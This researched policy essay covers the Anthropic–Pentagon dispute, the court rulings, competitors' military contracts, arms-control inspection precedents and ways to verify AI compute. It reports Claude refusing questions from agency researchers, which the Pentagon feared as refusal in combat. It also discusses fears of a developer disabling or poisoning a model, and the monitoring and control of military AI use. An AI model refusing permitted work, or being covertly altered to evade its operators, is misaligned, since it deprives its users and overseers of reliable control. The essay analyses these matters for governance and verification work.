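American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had raised no security concern about Anthropic's limits on military use. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

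Anthropic had different reasons for its limits on surveillance and weapons. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy scattered records of people's movements and purchases, and a model could then assemble them into profiles of everyone in a city. For weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to use force without human supervision. Better models could eventually resolve the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance.

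On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

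The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. As Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes, the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement but turned to a rarely used supply-chain law.

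The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two laws, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of Title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) complained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that one determination dated 3 March had reached it only on 19 March, after it had sued.

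### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Lin read the section as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

The Pentagon's factual case had also weakened. It rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that this was impossible, and the government did not rebut it. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

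She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

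Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. It barred the government only from enforcing the wider ban and the designation under section 3252.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under FASCSA. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On 25 September Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

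The majority relied heavily on a difference in wording. A lawyers' note on Mondaq explains that FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, introduce unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. The majority concluded that a supplier could pose such a risk without any hostile motive, because the way Anthropic had trained Claude might limit what the military could do, even if the company never touched the model after delivery. Anthropic's best factual point in the California case therefore did little to help it in the Washington case.

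Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority pointed to two incidents. In one, Claude would not answer questions from an agency's researchers, and in the other, Anthropic claimed that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during combat, and the majority found this fear reasonable. The majority also resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because the case concerned national security.

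On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. The majority also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to object, and treated the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice as harmless.

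Henderson thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as section 3252, so she would have ruled for Anthropic. One argument for her reading is that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often interpret a general word by the words around it. The majority could reply that Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other, presumably on purpose. Both readings are defensible, but the majority's covers a great deal of ordinary product design.

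The two courts also seem to have weighed the same incidents very differently. The questions Claude refused to answer for researchers appear to be the CDC's. Lin treated those refusals as a problem with the commercial version, and one that Anthropic had helped to solve. The disputed operation appears to be one that an Anthropic executive had questioned in a conversation with a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to stop it. These incidents are weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, which is much easier to show than that it was correct.

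On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Lin's injunction blocks the designation under section 3252, but the FASCSA designation remains in force. The FASCSA designation is narrower than the ban Hegseth announced, because a contractor can generally still use Claude for work unrelated to its Pentagon contracts. As of 19 October, according to Steptoe, the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the designation broadly.

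### Who should decide what is lawful

The best argument for the Pentagon is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither has comparable power over Amodei.

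Commanders also have a practical need to know before a battle what a tool will do. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If his account is accurate, that arrangement would work poorly in a war.

Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions. Amodei wrote in an email to Michael that the company's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This argument is strong for weapons, because manufacturers know how their products fail and can normally decline to sell them for uses they consider unsafe.

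Anthropic's best argument on surveillance is that a promise to keep uses "lawful" adds little protection where the law is out of date or the people making the promise can change it. The officials who want to use a model also interpret the law, sometimes in secret, and they can rewrite some of the rules themselves, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

AFPI's objection is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations, but weaker against a general limit that the buyer reads before signing, since a buyer who dislikes the limit can go elsewhere. The accountability argument also supports letting Congress set limits at least as much as it supports leaving them to the Pentagon. Congress could decide by statute whether the military may use AI to monitor Americans in bulk, so developers and officials would no longer have to settle the question in contract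 negotiations.

### The move to other models

The Pentagon did switch to other suppliers. In September Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Palantir's Maven system had stopped using Claude months earlier. He expected the remaining tenth or so of the classified work to move off Claude by the end of the month. He also said that, regardless of the dispute, relying on a single model had been a mistake because the leading model can change from month to month.

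Despite the ban, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, according to news reports in the California court record. Lin treated this kind of cooperation as evidence against the government's case, since the government was calling Anthropic an unacceptable risk at the same time.

Trained refusals limit the military less when it has several AI suppliers. If one model refuses a task, the user can give it to another, and neither developer will know. Refusals then prevent the task only if every available model refuses it.

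### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement forbids using its technology for mass surveillance inside the United States, control of autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. These look like Anthropic's two limits plus a third, so the Pentagon's acceptance is puzzling at first.

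The wording of *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which OpenAI published on 28 February, largely explains this. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes. The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause would probably weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, whereas Anthropic's limit did not depend on Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentional" leaves room for argument about Americans' data that an agency collects while targeting someone else.

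OpenAI also said that it would provide the model only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep cleared staff involved. These safeguards could work better than contract terms because they might let OpenAI see some of how the model is used. Cloud-only access also prevents the model from running on a drone that has lost its connection, though a connected drone could still receive instructions from it. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He runs a rival company and wrote the memo during the dispute, so his judgment deserves somewhat less weight.

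The contract records do not settle who is right. The 27 February amendment has a "System Oversight" section that might explain who monitors the model and what OpenAI can see, but the government redacted all of it. The documents also include the disputed request for a model that rarely refuses. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the request comes from drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such provision.

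Less is known about Google's terms. Under its 2025 prototype contract, Google was to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics and lead seminars on "responsible AI". By September 2026 the government had not released Google's contract for classified networks, and Google did not comment. The released Google documents contain no oversight section, but that is weak evidence about what the later, unreleased contract contains.

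The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the government use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The reported text discourages mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. It also reportedly requires Google to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* guesses that the other companies in the May agreements accepted the same terms as OpenAI.

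| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | National-security uses under a usage policy | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose, reportedly |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance without human oversight, reportedly |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Barred where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Human oversight expected, reportedly |
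| Evidence for the wording | Sworn statements and a court's findings | Company statements; a redacted contract | A press report |
| What the developer can see | No prompts, no risk scores | Unclear; the oversight terms are redacted | Not public |

Even if a contract were published in full, outsiders could not tell whether the Pentagon follows it, because the Pentagon controls nearly all the relevant records. To check a ban on mass surveillance, they would need the military's queries and an agreed definition of "mass". To check limits on autonomous weapons, they would need to know who approved each strike, what that person saw and how long the person had to decide.

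The Pentagon may also lack the data to monitor how military AI systems perform, because many of them are proprietary, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Pentagon sees how the military uses a model, but it may understand the model less well than the developer, which may not see that use.

A contract could require the Pentagon to keep prompts, answers and risk scores for a fixed period and let its inspector general sample them. It could also have the developer's cleared staff help interpret the findings. The company as a whole would learn nothing about operations. The public would learn only whether the inspector general had found breaches, which it is not told now.

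### When a safeguard becomes a supply risk

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for developers to keep limits on military use. According to the note on Mondaq, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual restrictions can all count as "manipulation" under FASCSA if they might deny the government a function it needs. A developer therefore cannot avoid the risk by moving a limit from the model to the contract. The National Law Review adds that a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs.

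Under the ruling, an official still has to decide that a particular safeguard endangers national security before it counts as a risk. The Pentagon is unlikely to object to protection against theft or loss of control, so the safeguards open to challenge are those that restrict the customer. Some of these, such as refusals to help make biological weapons, also protect the public, and the majority's reasoning, as lawyers have described it, does not clearly distinguish them from Anthropic's two limits.

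Trained refusals are the only one of the five limits that can work on a closed network without the customer's continuing cooperation. Outsiders can also test them, at least in the commercial version of a model. If developers remove refusals from government models to avoid a designation, checking the remaining limits will depend mostly on records that the Pentagon keeps and can withhold.

A developer that wants to keep a refusal could disclose it before the sale, let the Pentagon test it and ask the Pentagon to accept it in writing. The Pentagon would then find it harder to call the refusal an unexpected danger. This would protect the developer only partly, however, because Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms with the Pentagon from the start.

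## What nuclear and chemical inspections show about secret sites

A rival government has little reason to trust the Pentagon's records or an assessor whom Washington has cleared. States faced the same distrust when they negotiated limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Some of the procedures they agreed on let foreign inspectors enter secret sites, and others let inspectors do useful work in countries that keep part of their programme closed.

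### Inspecting the civilian side of a nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The standard terms are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

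The system depends mainly on accounting. Operators record what enters and leaves each part of a site and measure what remains. Inspectors check the measurements and work out how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A store that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg should end it with 90 kg. If inspectors find only 82 kg, the missing 8 kg is about what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. But measurements are never exact, and at a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy, and adds containment and surveillance, in practice seals and cameras.

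The NPT doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards, but all five have made "voluntary offer" agreements. The American agreement dates from 1977 and took effect in 1980. The US government gives the agency a list of facilities that have no "direct national security significance". The agency chooses which of them to inspect and follows the same procedures as in a country without nuclear weapons. The United States may withdraw material after notifying the agency. It may also remove a whole facility from the list, and in exceptional circumstances it may do so without advance notice.

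The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American civilian plants and nominates new ones for the list. Federal agencies then check each plant for national-security significance, and Congress reviews the list before it goes to the IAEA, according to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*. The NRC's *IAEA Safeguards* puts the list at close to 300 facilities in December 2020. The IAEA had selected about 20 for inspection in 40 years and was inspecting just one, a storage vault at Savannah River in South Carolina. Four fuel and enrichment plants sent it accounting data but were not inspected. The IAEA also selected few facilities in the other four countries. Hiroshima for Peace counts three each in China, France and Britain for 2020, and one in Russia.

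Inspecting more US sites would have achieved little, because the United States is already known to have nuclear weapons. The stated purpose of its safeguards agreement with the IAEA is to assure other countries that safeguards won't put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and the agreement limits the agency's spending to what that purpose requires.

The agency's annual findings reflect the difference in coverage. Every year since 2007, it has concluded that "all nuclear material" in South Korea remained in peaceful activities. For the five nuclear-weapon states, its finding covers only material in "selected facilities", and the agency adds that some may have been withdrawn as the agreements allow (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

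Washington or Beijing would probably find a voluntary offer the easiest kind of AI inspection to accept. Each government would list civilian data centres, and foreign inspectors would choose among them. The inspections could show that the listed commercial sites followed the rules and that rival companies faced similar burdens. They would reveal nothing about a classified network, and a government could remove a data centre from the list just before secret training began there.

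### Uranium for submarines

INFCIRC/153 forbids countries without nuclear weapons to divert material to nuclear explosives, but it allows some other military uses, of which submarine reactors are the main example. Paragraph 14 sets out how a state can take material out of IAEA safeguards for such a use:

1. The state informs the agency of the activity. It must make clear that using the material this way breaks no separate promise of peaceful use, and that the material will not go into nuclear weapons in the meantime.
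2. The state and the agency agree on the period or circumstances in which IAEA safeguards will not apply, as far as they can specify them.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside the system.
4. IAEA safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The agency may negotiate over timing, procedure and reporting. Its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

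More than fifty years later, no state has concluded such an arrangement. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* reports that Australia, Brazil and South Korea are in talks with the agency. South Korea, which held its first technical consultation on 8 October 2026, plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20%, whereas weapons typically use more than 90%. Submarines spend long periods at sea, where inspectors cannot reach the fuel. A South Korean official said the main challenge is letting the agency verify that nobody diverts the material while protecting military secrets.

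Governments also disagree about who must approve these arrangements. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that on 18 November China's ambassador argued that the agency's board and all its member states should decide how it monitors South Korea's fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. Britain had made a similar argument in September on behalf of Australia, which is acquiring nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help. In the Foreign Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), Britain promised that Australia's arrangement would go to the board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the board could reject it.

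Paragraph 14 is still better designed than the military exemption in the EU AI Act, which does not require anyone to give notice of using it. Under a rule like paragraph 14 for AI, a developer that moved 5,000 chips to a classified network would report their number and type and the date of the move. Ordinary checks would resume if the chips came back. The supervisor would not learn what the secret work was but could calculate an upper limit on the computing it involved.

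Suppliers can give states a reason to cooperate. The South Korean official said that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. Countries that export advanced chips could attach a similar condition to sales. That would put pressure on buyers but not on the United States, where most of the leading chips originate.

### India's separation plan

India never joined the NPT and has nuclear weapons. In 2006, to gain access to foreign nuclear trade, it agreed with the United States on a plan to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones. It promised to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under IAEA safeguards by 2014. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did a prototype fast breeder reactor, a type that can produce plutonium efficiently.

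India decided which of its nuclear facilities were civilian. A facility qualified if India judged it irrelevant to the country's strategic programme, but even a plant with no military role could be left off the civilian list if it stood in a larger complex that had one. India also decides whether each new reactor is civilian. But it has less freedom than the United States to withdraw a facility from safeguards later. IAEA safeguards on a listed facility normally end only when India and the agency agree that the facility is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. India reserved the right, however, to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies failed.

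The IAEA again concluded for 2024 that the Indian material and facilities under its safeguards remained in peaceful use. Critics of the plan worried that once India could import uranium for its civilian reactors, it could save its own scarce uranium for weapons. Inspectors might confirm every figure for the 14 reactors while the arrangement as a whole helped the weapons programme.

The same could happen with chips. If a country opened its commercial data centres to inspection and received more chips in return, it could assign its uninspected chips to military work. To prevent this, an agreement would have to limit the country's total number of chips, or at least record it.

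Under a rule like India's for larger complexes, a data centre on a military base could escape inspection even if all its work were civilian. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which is easiest before the data centre is built.

### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members and has no exemption for military sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague routinely visit declared plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory, including an undeclared military base. The convention sets a strict timetable:

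- The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority of its members.
- The host state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at the point of entry.
- Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- The team must reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival in the country, and the host must let it inside within 108 hours.
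- The inspection may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

Once inspectors are inside, the host may use managed access, which allows it to hide unrelated secrets as long as it still gives enough evidence to settle the question. It can remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

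The host may also ask for random selective access, in which inspectors choose a limited number of buildings to enter. Suppose a base has 20 similar buildings and the inspectors may enter five. If the host has hidden evidence in one building, the inspectors have a 25% chance of choosing that building. If the host has hidden evidence in three buildings, the chance that they choose at least one of them rises to about 60%. These figures assume that the host cannot move the evidence after the inspectors choose.

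No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the method has never been used against an unwilling host. Britain did try it during the negotiations, in practice inspections at some of its own sensitive sites. Governments may fear that they will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, or that the accused state will request an inspection in return. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, though that is hard to demonstrate.

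Managed access has more of a track record in nuclear inspections, where the IAEA uses it under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access than INFCIRC/153 alone. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an official analysis, explains that the American version of the protocol also lets the United States refuse to apply it wherever inspectors would gain access to activities of direct national-security significance. Managed access requires the host to find another way to answer the inspectors' question, but this exclusion removes that obligation.

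Managed access would need different rules at a data centre. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects secrets without hiding most of the evidence, which is in pipes, tanks and soil. An AI inspector needs evidence from the computers themselves. The host of an AI inspection would also benefit more from the delay before inspectors enter, which can last up to five days from the first notice. That may be too short to clean every trace of a nerve agent from a building, but it is long enough to stop a training run and delete its logs. An AI agreement would need records that start before anyone requests an inspection and that the host cannot secretly alter.

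### Sealed measurements and a yes-or-no answer

Sometimes the object that inspectors need to measure is secret. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to solve this problem for plutonium from dismantled weapons. Both countries wanted to show that they had permanently removed the material from military use, but the exact mass and composition of a weapon component could reveal how the weapon worked.

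The partners developed an information barrier, equipment that examines secret data and releases only an agreed answer. An operator places a sealed container inside a shielded chamber. Detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons it emits. A computer in the same enclosure compares the readings with agreed thresholds to check whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is low enough for weapons-grade material, and whether the mass exceeds a minimum. The inspectors see only a light for each question, green for yes and red for no. If anyone opens the enclosure during a measurement, the equipment shuts down and erases the data.

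Building a measuring device that both sides would trust was harder than taking the measurements. The host has to be certain that the device cannot leak secrets, and the inspectors have to be certain that it has not been rigged to pass every item. The inspectors can test it on unclassified plutonium with known properties, but a dishonest host might program it to behave differently with real weapons material. One proposed solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and another to take apart.

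The partners demonstrated prototypes and drafted a model agreement, but the initiative ended in 2002 without either country placing weapons plutonium under it. It is good evidence that such a device can work, but not that governments will use one.

For AI, an information barrier could compare the model on a classified network with the one that outsiders tested, a job that might otherwise fall to a cleared engineer. Using a barrier to check whether a model is safe would be much harder, since nobody has agreed on thresholds for safety. Inspectors would also learn very little from a failed match, because the barrier would show the same red light whether the military had removed the model's safeguards or merely taught it some abbreviations.

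### Biopreparat and the visits of 1992

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then violated it on an enormous scale. Much of the secret work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical enterprise that the government had founded in the early 1970s. Biopreparat made real vaccines and other medicines, but it also employed thousands of people to develop plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons.

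Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but had little idea of its scale until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw fermenters and aerosol test chambers that were hard to explain as medical research, although their hosts denied any offensive work. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

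In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on reciprocal visits. Teams could visit non-military biological sites at any time with unrestricted access, and could take samples, conduct interviews and make recordings, subject to protection for commercial secrets. A working group was to negotiate the rules for visits to military sites.

British and American teams visited Russian civilian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then made return visits, including to facilities of the American drug company Pfizer, though nobody had produced serious evidence that Pfizer was making weapons. The three governments never agreed on rules for military sites, and the visits stopped in 1994. The main biological institutes of Russia's defence ministry have remained closed to foreign inspectors.

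Biopreparat shows that a civilian label proves little, since visitors could have toured its vaccine lines and seen legitimate work. An insider revealed far more than outside observation had, which is a strong argument for protecting AI employees who report violations. The collapse of the visits shows the risk of opening civilian sites first and promising to settle access to military ones later, because Russia had little reason to settle it once the civilian visits were under way. Reciprocity also burdened private companies. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, the equivalent of Pfizer might be a developer that does no military work but has to show its data centres to Chinese inspectors.

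### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The accounting equation works for plutonium because a thief who takes 8 kg from a store leaves 8 kg less behind. But if someone copies a trained model to a classified network, the original file stays where it was, and the developer's inventory still balances. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

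Civilian and military AI models are also harder to tell apart than civilian and military plutonium. Inspectors can measure plutonium's composition and agree in advance on what counts as weapons-grade. A government model may differ from the commercial one only by further training, and inspectors would have to run it to find out what the training changed. The military might refuse to let them run it if the training data were secret.

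AI chips resemble nuclear material in that they are physical objects that a few companies manufacture in known quantities. Large sites are hard to conceal because satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines, and purchases leave records. A data centre with 100,000 chips draws about 140 megawatts if each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A site with 5,000 chips needs only about 7 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary-looking building on a military base.

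| | Plutonium | A trained model | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if someone diverts it | The store has less | The original is still there | The count falls, unless the chips stay in place and only the work changes |
| How to tell military from civilian | Measure its composition | Test its behaviour, if allowed | Impossible from the chip alone |
| How long a change of use takes | Often days to months, depending on its form | Minutes to copy, longer to retrain | Minutes |
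| How to find a hidden stock | Particles on surfaces, purchases, intelligence | Mostly a leak or a defector | Power use, buildings and purchases, if the site is large |

Inspectors cannot tell what chips are being used for by counting them, because the same cluster can serve a chatbot in the morning and train a government model in the afternoon. After counting the chips, inspectors also need technical methods for checking what the chips are computing.

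Undeclared sites are a problem for both technologies. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the older IAEA system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, and did some of the work at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors were visiting. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed this, states created the Additional Protocol.

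Even with the protocol, the agency is slow to conclude that a country has no hidden programme. In 2025 it reached its broadest conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 of the 138 states that had both the protocol and a comprehensive agreement, according to Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. For the other 63, it could vouch only for declared material. AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the dust samples that can reveal undeclared enrichment, so they would probably be even slower or less certain.

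### What AI inspectors could borrow

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear programme, and discusses three of the tools in detail.

She rates the first tool, a database of public information, as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting as medium because developers already publish some information about their models but decide how much. She rates the third tool, a complete inventory of the hardware at each data centre, as low because no international body has the power to demand it.

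Her ratings measure how easily people could adopt a tool. For classified work, the tools that are easier to adopt seem to reveal less. A public database might record that the Pentagon is building a data centre, but it would rarely show what the chips inside are doing. A hardware inventory would at least limit the amount of hidden work, but it is the least likely of the three to exist soon. Krawec's more useful lesson may be that the IAEA compares what states declare with what its inspectors measure and what it learns elsewhere. To go unnoticed, a false declaration has to agree with evidence that the state doesn't control. Inspectors could similarly compare a developer's declared chip count with manufacturers' sales and a site's electricity use.

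Harack and colleagues think that rules on the computing done in data centres are unverifiable today but could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate deserves some weight because they assume that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret purposes, and that developers can spread training across many small sites. But they expect verification of detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years.

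Baker's study of three kinds of nuclear agreement supports a similar view. It covered bans on acquiring weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on tests. The strongest verification system in each category had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. This record is encouraging but small, and it would not include violations that nobody discovered.

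The treaties on arsenals are the most relevant to classified AI work because they covered military sites directly. The two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let the other side's inspectors visit. Counting the chips in a military data centre would arguably be less intrusive. But both countries already knew a great deal about each other's missiles from satellites, and each wanted limits on the other's. Neither condition clearly holds for military AI. Baker thinks states are less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI, at least while they treat AI security as a fairly low priority.

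He recommends two preparations: developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and starting with an incomplete system that governments can quickly extend. Nuclear history supports the second, since IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later covered every declared nuclear facility in most countries. But the 1992 visits are a reason not to rely on it too much. The agreement behind them had only a working group, which each government could block, whereas the IAEA was a permanent organisation with inspectors, a budget and a board that could propose stronger rules after Iraq. A first AI agreement limited to civilian data centres would have a better chance of expanding if it created a permanent inspectorate and required, from the start, a count of the chips each country keeps outside those centres.

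## Checking computing power and training runs without revealing secrets

A rival that knew how many chips a country keeps outside its open data centres would know how much secret computing that country could do. The rival would need more evidence to learn what any of the chips are doing, and the owner will want to supply it without revealing models, training data or military plans.

Two long studies examine how a state could do this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent "layers" of verification: features built into chips, network monitoring, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses similar methods. It was written for the Machine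 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

Both studies assume that the cheater may be a government with plenty of money and skilled engineers, an assumption that suits military work. Baker and colleagues concentrate on jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months. Inspectors could easily mistake a smaller job for measurement error, and looking for it would mean intruding on many more computers.

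### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts, which together would show that a state is complying:

- The work that the state declares really took place as described.
- That work follows the rules.
- The known data centres did no large undeclared jobs.
- The state has no hidden data centres large enough to matter.

A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so excellent results on three checks do not make up for a poor result on the other. The first three checks are impossible at an exempt military data centre because the owner declares no work there. The other state may know that the building exists, but it has no declared work to compare with the chips' activity. It can still try to find out how many chips are inside.

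The table compares the main methods. Its last column is a judgement based on how each method works and on the rules that protect classified networks.

| Method | What it reveals | What stays hidden | Readiness | At a classified site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Number, type and place of declared chips | What the chips do; chips left off the list | Months, though tracing chips already sold is slow | Workable for totals, awkward for locations |
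| Site inspection | Whether the listed chips are there | What they are computing | Usable now | Possible with managed access |
| Satellite, energy and customs data | Large buildings, heat, power use, shipments | Small or disguised sites; the work inside | In use for other treaties | Works without consent, but reveals little |
| Network monitoring | Data passing between chips | Encrypted traffic; links without a monitor | Needs development and perhaps new hardware | Very unlikely |
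| Power and other sensors | Roughly how hard the chips are working | The purpose of the work; small jobs | Needs development | Conceivable, if only a total leaves the site |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work is genuine | Undeclared work | Needs a machine that both sides trust | Unlikely |
| Features built into chips | Potentially the exact code and data | Anything run on older or hacked chips | Years, and probably new chips | Unlikely |
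| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | What a small, loyal team conceals | Among the soonest | Weak without special permission to talk |

### Counting the chips

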